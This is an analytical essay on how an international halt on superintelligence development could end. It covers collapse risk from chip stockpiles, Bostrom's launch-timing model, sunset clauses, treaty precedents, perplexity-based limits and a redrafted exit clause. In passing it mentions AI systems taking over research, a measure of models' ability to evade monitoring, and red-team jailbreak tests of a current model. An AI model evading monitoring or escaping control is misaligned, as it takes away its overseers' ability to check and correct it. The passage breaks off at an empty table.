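The speed of this race would depend heavily on the number of chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, examines how fast an intelligence explosion could happen if Plan A, under which companies keep building data centres, broke down. In an intelligence explosion, AIs take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes it about five times as fast. Under Plan A, the world's computing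 power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it could take as little as a day.

The published research would add to the danger, because a government that abandoned the deal could immediately use every published algorithm that regulators had banned.

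MIRI's halt should let much less of both accumulate, because it restricts research and gives companies little reason to build for frontier training. But it doesn't stop chip production. If the world's computing power grew tenfold during the halt, then by the same estimate a year-long intelligence explosion would take about ten weeks. That is a much smaller change than under Plan A, but it would still leave governments far less time to notice and react.

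How much harm a collapsed halt would do depends on how dangerous the race already was. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster can't do much more harm. If the risk would otherwise have been 10%, a faster restart could be much worse than never having made a deal. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, so they have less to fear from a failed halt than most of the people they are trying to persuade.

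### Suspicion of a secret project

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a hidden project was close to building ASI might end the agreement and build it themselves. Their suspicion could end the halt even if they were wrong.

A large stock of chips makes this choice harder because it shortens the time a rival would need to go from breaking the rules to having ASI. If that would take a year, inspectors have months to investigate, but if it would take two weeks, leaders may feel they have to act on a rumour.

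Forethought doubts that Plan A's mutual threat to destroy new data centres would keep the halt from collapsing. A government would have to detect a violation within days and destroy the data centres before the other side had copied its models elsewhere. It would also have to be willing to destroy them. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, but under Plan A the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres after a violation, because China would then lose its own.

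China might be worse off for carrying out the threat. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both lost their new data centres, they would be left with the chips stored since before the deal, and China would have only about a tenth of the United States' computing power. To prevent a quick recovery, each government would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and new robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the economy.

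Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would remove hesitation, but also a person's last chance to recognise a false alarm. Friedman adds that building data centres to be easy targets could give governments a reason to seize or sabotage them first.

MIRI left switches of this kind out of its draft. This avoids these dangers but means the chips would still exist if the halt collapsed.

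### Dismantling chip production

One reader of the Plan A scenario proposed destroying many of the chips, along with the factories, the lithography machines that print their circuits, and the equipment needed to build those machines. This reader would also disperse the teams who know how to use that equipment. Another reader proposed shutting down the existing lithography machines and making no more, so that the stock of chips would shrink as chips wore out. The second reader thought even that would take years or require large payments to the companies.

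Dismantling chip production would make a secret project more likely to overtake the public ones, which is Daniel Kokotajlo's worry about any full stop. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the world's chips and governments destroyed nine tenths of the rest, the hidden chips would make up about 13% of all that remained. The reply to the proposal from the AI Futures Project describes a secret project with 100,000 chips that, by 2040, has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient. That project wouldn't matter much under Plan A but might be decisive in a world with few other chips.

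The reply leaves open which way things would go. Hidden chips wear out too, and without factories nobody could replace them, so the secret project would have to succeed fairly soon. The harm the proposal would cause is a bigger problem. The proposal predicts little harm outside the AI industry apart from a stock market crash, whereas the reply describes people learning to live without computers. The actual harm would depend on whether governments could remove the most advanced factories and keep those that supply cars, phones and hospitals.

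A milder version would ban new chips and factories without destroying the old ones. Forethought leans towards starting this way and then improving AI slowly through better software. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could build more data centres, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones they already had. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and larger models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than small ones whose reasoning they can't. Someone at Lightcone Infrastructure, where Arnold works, guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving.

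### Early collapse and permanence

Someone who expects the halt to collapse early will want researchers to use the time quickly. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the scenario's position that people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal is stable and that more capable AIs would either add little to safety or add more risk than they were worth. It also reports the scenario's view that even a well-implemented Plan S would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race.

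The stability of a halt doesn't settle the question for everyone. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares's view that people working on alignment with AIs would probably converge on wrong answers. If so, a short halt would be no reason to train more capable models, because researchers would only reach the wrong answers sooner. Soares thinks Plan S could work, and hopes that trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

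Someone who expects the halt to become permanent will want an expiry date, so that it ends unless governments renew it. But a permanent halt would have to last far longer than Lifland's rate implies. At that rate, the chance that a halt stays intact for a century is below 0.02%. For an even chance, the yearly risk of collapse would have to be below 0.7%, less than a tenth of his figure.

Both sides could be partly right. If the risk of collapse is high at first and then falls, most halts would collapse early, and the few that survived might last far longer than they should. An expiry date in the fifth year would then give a wavering government an easy way out while the halt was fragile. A date in the thirtieth year would avoid that and affect only the minority of halts that had lasted long enough to become entrenched. Measures such as dismantling chip factories would protect the halt in its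 early years but make it harder to end later, even after researchers had solved alignment.

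## How long a halt is worth its cost

A halt that neither collapses nor becomes permanent still delays any benefits of ASI. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of ageing and disease, and an aligned ASI might save many of them. Even the best alignment methods would probably leave some risk, so governments must decide how much to accept before they lift the halt. If they wait for the risk to fall further, some people who might have lived to benefit will die.

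Bostrom, who also warned that a halt might become permanent, has tried to calculate the best time to launch ASI. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for later work. He says his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that without ASI, the average person alive today has 40 years left. He assumes that if ASI goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If ASI goes badly, he assumes that everyone dies at once.

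Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Launching now gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is therefore better if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

By this measure, people alive today should prefer launching now to never launching if the risk of annihilation is below about 97%. The limit is so high because success would multiply their remaining years by 35. If ASI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

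When a critic objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom answered that he was showing the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, not calling that risk acceptable. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. MIRI doesn't propose a permanent ban on launching superintelligence, so the more relevant calculation is how long to wait.

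### When waiting stops paying

Suppose safety research reduces the risk steadily, so that after t years it is:

P(t) = P₀e^(−kt)

Here P₀ is the risk today and k is the rate of safety progress. If k is 0.1, the risk falls by roughly a tenth of its current level each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before ASI, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If people launch ASI after t years, their expected remaining years are:

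E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the time they live while waiting. The second is the share of them still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives:

m₀(1 − P) = kP + m₁

The left side is the loss from waiting another year, in which a fraction m₀ of people die who would each have had a chance of 1 − P of the long life. The right side is the gain, which is the fall in risk, kP, plus a small amount for the year itself. Solving for P gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

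P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Bostrom's appendix solves the same equation for the launch date instead, which is t* = (1/k) × ln(P₀/P*).

If the risk starts at 90% and k is 0.1, people should launch when it has fallen to about 19%, which takes 15 years. By waiting a sixteenth year, the average survivor would lose about 28 expected years and gain about the same. If k is 0.01, people should launch after 26 years, even though the chance of killing everyone would still be 69%. Another year of research would reduce that risk by only 0.7 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die waiting.

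| Rate of safety progress (k) | Risk at launch | Wait, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | None |
| 0.01 | 69% | 26 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 5% | 6 years |
| 2 | 1% | 2 years |

The best wait is shorter when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk, so the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch rises towards 97%, the highest at which launching now is better than never launching. A starting risk of 90% is already below that limit. When progress is very fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but researchers reach it within a few years. If the risk starts at 90%, no steady rate of progress justifies waiting much more than 26 years.

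### How the assumptions change the wait

Bostrom adds three complications to this model. People may care less about years in the distant future, life after ASI may be better as well as longer, and people may dislike gambling with the years they already have. The table adds these one at a time, for a starting risk of 95%.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
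| Years of life only | 31 years | 15 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 93 years | 17 years |
| Life after ASI also twice as good | 44 years | 13 years |
| Aversion to risk as well | 46 years | 14 years |

(Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years for the first entry. A reader who recoded the model found the mistake, and the formula gives 31.4.)

Changing the assumptions hardly affects the best wait at the faster rate of progress, but can triple it at the slower rate. Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and progress is slow but not negligible, and he treats this as a special case. MIRI's beliefs are close to that case, though, so his model is much more compatible with a long halt than its reputation suggests.

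The model also overstates how many people would die in the early years of a halt. The 170,000 daily deaths are about 0.8% of the world's population a year, but the model uses 2.5%. That rate gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die later. If 1% died each year, which allows for some ageing, the stopping risk at k = 0.1 would be 8% instead of 19%, and the wait would be 24 years instead of 15.

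Better medicine would also justify a longer wait. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch ASI. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without ASI. The complaint is fair, especially for a halt like MIRI's, which would still allow medical AI.

Bostrom's more detailed model supports the opposite conclusion. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could turn into ASI, because they can then study that system directly. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 95%, the best pause lasts 6.3 years. By then the risk is still about 38%, but research has become too slow to justify more waiting.

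He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's halt would come before anyone had such a system, when he expects slower progress. Larsen and MIRI disagree about largely the same issue, which is whether researchers can safely study very capable models. If they can't, the period of fast progress never comes, and hurrying towards it is a mistake.

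### Present and future people

If ASI kills everyone, it also prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom leaves this out by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003, he did count future generations, and showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, shows how much this choice matters. For humanity as a whole, the cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys it first. Let h be that chance each year. If almost all the value of the future comes after ASI, the stopping risk is:

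h/(h + k)

Suppose h is 0.1% and the starting risk is 90%. If k = 0.1, humanity should wait 45 years, until the risk falls to 1%. If k = 0.01, it should wait about 230 years, until the risk falls to 9%. The corresponding waits for people alive today were 15 and 26 years. In a more dangerous world where h is 1%, humanity's wait at k = 0.1 would fall to about 23 years.

Philosophers disagree about whether merely possible people should count. Elliott's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* gives the main intuition on each side. One is that future lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable. The other is that declining to create a happy person makes nobody who exists worse off. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* defends a version of the second, person-affecting view. On this view, a drowning stranger has a complaint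 against someone who walks past, but a happy person who is never created has no complaint, because they never exist.

Even on such a view, existing people may care about what happens after them. In a reply to Bostrom, Jan Kulveit objected that the model ignores people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that some people would accept a longer wait for their grandchildren's sake, but others would want a shorter one for their parents' sake, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. This answer covers only relatives who are already alive. Bostrom conceded that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, and said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

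*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, gives another reason to distinguish dying of old age from dying with everyone else, which Bostrom's formula treats as equally bad. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but that doesn't protect against extinction.

How much people care about posterity is also disputed. One participant in the discussion cited falling birth rates and weak climate policy as evidence that people care little. Another replied that governments plan centuries ahead when storing nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. Both can be right, since people may care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

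Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also calculated what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who considered only themselves would do best to launch in eight months. With the sacrifice, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

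### Who accepts the risk

Bostrom compares launching ASI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, but patients normally have to agree to an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that most people would think it insane to even be asked whether they would accept a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

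Bostrom had already answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that someone can work out the trade-offs of an operation to help a patient decide, without claiming the right to decide for them. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation. But if people understood the calculation and still refused, a government that went ahead because of their life expectancy would be overruling them for their own supposed good.

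The best level of risk to accept would also differ from person to person. By the formula above, with k = 0.1, someone with eight years left to live should accept a risk of about 55%, and someone with sixty years left about 14%, so the result of a vote would partly depend on how many old people a country has. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or unhappy have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

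The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One reader worried that a nearly successful ASI might obey a few powerful people, who could then mistreat everyone else forever. Longer lives would make that mistreatment worse, and anyone who takes the possibility seriously would want it to be very unlikely before a launch.

### MIRI's inputs

MIRI rejects most of the numbers that favour an early launch. It puts the present risk above 90% and expects ordinary research to make slow progress. It also doesn't expect the risk to decline smoothly. If governments rely on human intelligence augmentation, the risk might stay at 90% for 45 years and then fall to, say, 5% when the augmented researchers solve alignment.

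By Bostrom's measure, a 45-year halt could be worthwhile in this case even if future generations counted for nothing. Launching now would give people alive today 140 expected years. After a 45-year wait, only about a third of them would still be alive, but the survivors would have a 95% chance of the long life, which would raise the average for everyone alive today to about 460 years.

That assumes the halt lasts. If it collapsed after ten years and left the risk at 90%, people would get about 118 expected years, fewer than if they had launched immediately. The halt would then be worth trying only if it had at least a 6% chance of lasting the full 45 years. By Lifland's figures, the chance is below 6% if the yearly risk of collapse stays constant, and above 6% if that risk falls after the early years.

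Better estimates wouldn't remove all disagreement about whether to lift the halt. MIRI considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In Bostrom's basic model, people facing a 10% risk should launch superintelligence at once unless another year of research would cut that risk by about a fifth.

### A threshold for an exit rule

Bostrom's model does offer a way to decide when the risk is low enough, which MIRI's conditions lack. Governments could lift the halt when the risk falls below a threshold that depends on how fast research is still reducing it. At a risk of 30%, for example, they would keep waiting if k were 0.1 but launch if k were 0.01. Governments that gave weight to future generations could use the same method with a much lower threshold.

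If death rates and the rate of progress stay the same, the risk threshold for launching doesn't move, and the risk gets closer to it every year. A later generation would therefore stop waiting at the same level of risk, so such a rule wouldn't postpone the launch forever. One reader feared that it would, because people told to wait three years today might redo the calculation next year and get the same answer.

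Under this rule, though, governments should accept more risk the slower safety research goes. A government that wanted ASI early could cut funding for alignment research and then argue that waiting had become pointless. To prevent this, a treaty would have to base k on what researchers could achieve with adequate support.

Nobody knows that figure. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a related problem, in which a regulator promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's example, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous within 30 months. The regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity, and the regulator has to write the rule before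 knowing it.

Underestimating k, the rate at which the risk falls, could lead governments to end a halt much too early. Suppose the risk starts at 90% and governments believe that k is 0.01 when it is really 0.1. They would launch after less than three years, when the risk was still 69%, and people alive today would have about 400 expected years of life. If governments had known the true rate, they would have waited until the risk was 19%, and people would have had about 780.

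Governments would also have to know the risk, and experts' estimates of it run from about 1% to 99%. A pessimist and an optimist could accept the same formula and evidence, yet the pessimist could conclude that the halt should last for decades and the optimist that it should end tomorrow. Governments would have to agree on whose estimates to trust before they could use the formula.

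## Sunset clauses, review bodies and other ways to write an exit

Before a halt begins, governments that disagree about how dangerous ASI is can still agree on what will happen if they later disagree about ending it. If the halt continues until everyone votes to lift it, any one government can keep it in place, whereas if it lapses on a set date unless everyone votes to renew it, any one government can let it end. With two governments of equal weight, one of these rules has to apply, and each favours one side.

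### Finke's proposal

Lennart Finke's 2026 paper deals most directly with this choice. Finke imagines the NATO countries and China limiting the computation used in training, then raising the limit in steps as certain conditions are met. Finke judges each possible condition by its accuracy, its verifiability, how much freedom it leaves a government to change its mind, and whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties. Finke ranks accuracy as most important and precedent as least, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

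Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. At the start, the parties create an organisation that spends those years working out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. These have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties then vote on the conditions, because some governments will worry more than others and an organisation acting alone might be too lax or too strict. If they can't agree, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government can also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

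The idea comes from the treaties on the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to study the problem but did not commit to cutting emissions. Two years later, they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did, so Finke would impose the limits first and leave only the exit conditions for later. MIRI's draft has no procedure for choosing exit conditions, and Finke's proposal would supply one.

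The weak point is deadlock, because extending the agreement also takes a joint decision. If the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, the limits expire after five years. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could decide instead, but that would work only if the United States and China each accepted that others could outvote them.

Five years is also a short time to learn how to align ASI. The term is short partly because Finke assumes a much weaker agreement than MIRI's. It limits only computation, so AI keeps improving through better methods and data, and governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. A thirty-year promise to keep such an agreement might not be reliable. MIRI's draft also restricts research and controls chips, so it could support a longer term.

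The two proposals differ on how long withdrawal should take. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a signatory that needs longer than that to leave might fall behind. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months to allow time to remove the departing country's chips.

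### Five designs in a deadlock

| Design | What the parties have to agree on | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry on a date unless renewed | Continuing the halt | The halt ends |
| Unlimited duration with regular reviews | Ending the halt | The halt continues |
| Release when listed criteria are met | Whether the criteria are met | The halt continues, unless someone else is the judge |
| Raising the limits in steps | Each new step | The limit stays where it is |
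| Delegation to a scientific body | Nothing, unless they want to overrule the body | The body's decision stands |

Listed criteria seem to avoid the problem, since a criterion is either met or not. Finke describes some that governments could use. They could publish a list of unsolved problems, as mathematicians did with the Millennium Prize Problems, and lift the halt once researchers had solved them. They could instead require a capable model whose outputs people can fully explain from its internal workings, or one that paid testers can't trick into producing harmful output.

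Researchers have tried something like the last of these on a current system. Testers attacked it for about 3,000 hours, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments could have cited the first result to justify resuming development or the second to justify continuing the halt. The criterion would have needed to specify how many people could try and for how long, and it would still have covered only misuse.

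Delegation moves the disagreement from governments to scientists. It works only if the governments obey, which they are most likely to do when little is at stake. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority of the parties can then tighten the schedule for phasing out a chemical, even for countries that voted against. Those countries were giving up particular refrigerants and solvents, and manufacturers were finding substitutes. More would be at stake in a halt on ASI, because the United States and China would be letting other people decide when their main rival could build it.

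### What other treaties did

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not simply end the treaty. Many countries without nuclear weapons thought the nuclear powers had been slow to disarm, and in 1995 they used the decision to bargain. They agreed to an indefinite extension in return for a stronger review process and a promise to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished it that year, but it has never entered into force.

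After 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse. They still met the nuclear powers at a review conference every five years, but these conferences have no effect on how long the treaty lasts. The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty continued. Scher and colleagues borrowed the review conferences for MIRI's draft, but not the NPT's decision in the 25th year on how long to extend the treaty.

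A treaty with a fixed term can expire before its replacement is ready, as the first START treaty on nuclear weapons did in December 2009. New START took effect fourteen months later. It had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the United States and Russia agreed to in 2021 with two days left. When it expired in February 2026, no new treaty replaced it. The first gap did little harm, because both governments said they would go on respecting the old limits, and building a larger arsenal takes years. A gap of fourteen months in a halt on AI would be far more dangerous, since it would leave time for many large training runs.

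The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had several expiry dates. The main limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last about ten years, and the cap on enrichment levels was to last fifteen. Inspectors could monitor Iran's supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. Ending the limits before the inspections makes sense for AI as well, because governments could relax the limits while inspectors were still watching. But opponents of a deal can treat its earliest expiry date as the day it fails. When President Trump left the deal in 2018, years before the main limits were due to end, he called its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable".

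The Iran deal also let a permanent member of the Security Council use its veto, which normally blocks action, to restore UN sanctions. If a government in the deal complained of a serious violation, the lifted sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month over Russian and Chinese objections. A cautious government might agree more readily to raise the limit on AI training if it knew that it could bring the old limit back alone. But that would not restore the situation from before new models were trained under the higher limit.

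The ban on mining in Antarctica is the closest precedent for a very long halt. Governments signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1998. It has no expiry date, although people often say that it expires in 2048. From that year, any country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty can call a conference to review the ban, and changing it will become somewhat easier. Even then, the ban can't end until a binding system for regulating mining is in force. If a conference adopts a change but too few countries ratify it within three years, any party can announce that it is leaving, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later.

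Two parts of this would suit AI. Governments would have to build a system for supervising ASI before they could lift the halt, so they couldn't go straight from a prohibition to a race. And a few holdouts couldn't delay ratification forever without the treaty losing members. Nobody has tested the arrangement, though, and few companies want to mine under the Antarctic ice, whereas many already want to build ASI.

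### The case against an expiry date

If companies expect a halt to end on a particular day, they will prepare for it. They can buy land, arrange electricity and hire engineers, and by the last year they will have spent a lot of money on the assumption that governments won't renew the halt. Finke points out that the parties might have to tighten the rules to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to apply pressure.

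The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and let any party end it from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for every party two years later. Japanese designers had already begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when Japan gave notice, and construction started in 1937.

An expiry date also lets a government bargain by threatening not to renew. The countries that did this over the NPT wanted disarmament, which was at least related to the treaty. Under a halt on AI, China might demand an end to American export controls, or the United States might demand concessions on trade. The government that feared ASI more would have to make the concessions, because it would lose more if the halt lapsed. Each government would therefore have a reason to appear less worried than it was,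 just when both needed to discuss the danger honestly.

Frequent renewals also give a halt more chances to end by accident. Suppose the two governments have a 10% chance of deadlock at each renewal. A halt with a five-year term would need eight renewals before its 45th year, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With a fifteen-year term it would need only two, and the chance is 81%. Both figures leave out the risk that a government abandons the halt between renewals.

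### The case for an expiry date

Officials may never decide whether a rule is still necessary unless they have to, as the whaling moratorium shows. A set expiry date forces them to defend the rule in public and puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it.

An expiry date has to have real force, and sometimes it does. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Most Americans still supported the ban in 2004, but Congress didn't vote to renew it, and it lapsed. Swiss politicians keep extending their moratorium on genetically modified crops. These cases suggest that an expiry date makes politicians decide whether to continue a measure, or at least makes inaction a decision, but doesn't ensure that they decide well.

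An expiry date might also make governments more willing to sign. A president who would never accept an unlimited ban on the most valuable technology might accept a fifteen-year ban. Finke's concern for sovereignty supports this, since a government that sees a lawful way out has less reason to cheat.

The choice of default depends mostly on which mistake would be worse. If the risk is as high as MIRI estimates, no government should accept a rule that ends the halt because two delegations failed to agree. If the risk is 1%, prolonging the halt needlessly for a decade would be the worse mistake. A single default for all cases is therefore unlikely to satisfy both sides.

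### Limits based on perplexity

A number that everyone could measure would leave less to argue about. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the actual next word, or piece of a word, a probability pᵢ at each of N places in the text, then:

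loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Pachocki considers progress at predicting text the key to understanding progress in AI generally.

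Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. This isn't a halt, because companies would keep developing AI between steps, but governments could use the same design to end one by lowering the minimum permitted perplexity in stages.

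Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The companies could therefore use perplexity to decide when to stop, but not when to start again, because a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether anyone can control it. To decide when to restart, they would need to define the milestone, which is the same problem that MIRI leaves open.

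Kaplan also doubts that perplexity works as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists three problems. Perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Developers can change the score by setting up the training or formatting the test differently. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

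His figures show the first problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, the less capable of the two.

A perplexity limit would also give companies a reason to make their models score badly on tests, when they normally try to make them score well. A company could, for example, train on less of the kind of text used in the test and make up the lost ability later. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast losses fall. A treaty would need a common test that inspectors kept secret and ran themselves.

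In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow AI down. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held under a treaty, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a fixed perplexity limit would only slow AI rather than halt it, allowing about eight years of progress at the present rate over fifteen years.

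Anthropic would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear. In a treaty, though, each added measure would give the parties something else to dispute, and a government that wanted to block a step could cite whichever measure looked worst.

### Waiting for a fixed number of days

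Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a simpler rule for companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but wants laws that keep AI from improving itself at full speed. A company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

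The wait has the most definite exit of any design because it ends automatically, without anyone having to certify anything. For the same reason, it can end before anyone knows whether the model is safe. METR took about two months to review Anthropic's August risk report, so 60 days might be just enough for outside experts to examine a model, but 14 days would be too few. Even then, an alarming review would change nothing unless somebody had the power to extend the wait.

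A wait of this kind also gains less time than it seems to. Gould and Bostock tested it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. Waiting 60 days after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because companies would keep doing research with their previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei hopes that pacing could gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals wouldn't.

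In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This exit condition is also definite, but it depends on China's behavior rather than on whether ASI has become safe. American officials would also judge China's intentions alone, with companies eager for them to reach a particular answer.

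Timed waits could be more useful at the end of a halt than as a substitute for one. Each time governments raised the training limit, they could ban the use of the new models in AI research for 90 days while experts tested them, with an automatic extension if the experts objected.

### A redrafted clause

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China must both agree before anyone can relax the limits. The following clause would replace that rule with a fifteen-year term, an independent panel and a renewal vote. The numbers are illustrative.

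1. The limits on training and research last fifteen years. The chip registers and inspections have unlimited duration.
2. A panel of fifteen scientists begins work in the first year. The United States appoints five, China appoints five, and the other parties elect five. No member may work for an AI developer or for the Coalition Technical Body.
3. By the end of year five, the panel proposes exit conditions that cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. The Executive Council has two years to change them by consensus. If it doesn't, the panel's version applies.
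4. In year fourteen, the panel votes on whether the conditions hold and publishes its reasons. A finding that they hold needs ten votes, including at least two from each superpower's appointees.
5. If the panel finds that the conditions hold, the Strict Threshold rises tenfold at the end of the term unless both superpowers vote to renew the halt. Otherwise, the halt continues for another five years unless both vote to end it.
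6. The panel votes again before each further increase. Any eight members can restore the previous limit.
7. Article I, which bans ASI, does not apply to a project that the panel approves by the majority in paragraph 4.

The fifth paragraph is the most important because it lets the panel's finding decide what happens if the two governments disagree, so neither continuing nor ending the halt is always the default. The third paragraph follows Finke's two-stage plan but removes the deadlock, because the panel's conditions apply if the governments can't agree on others. Loosening a limit takes ten votes and tightening it takes eight, because setting a limit too high could cause irreversible harm.

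| Situation in year fifteen | MIRI's draft | Simple expiry after 15 years | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|---|
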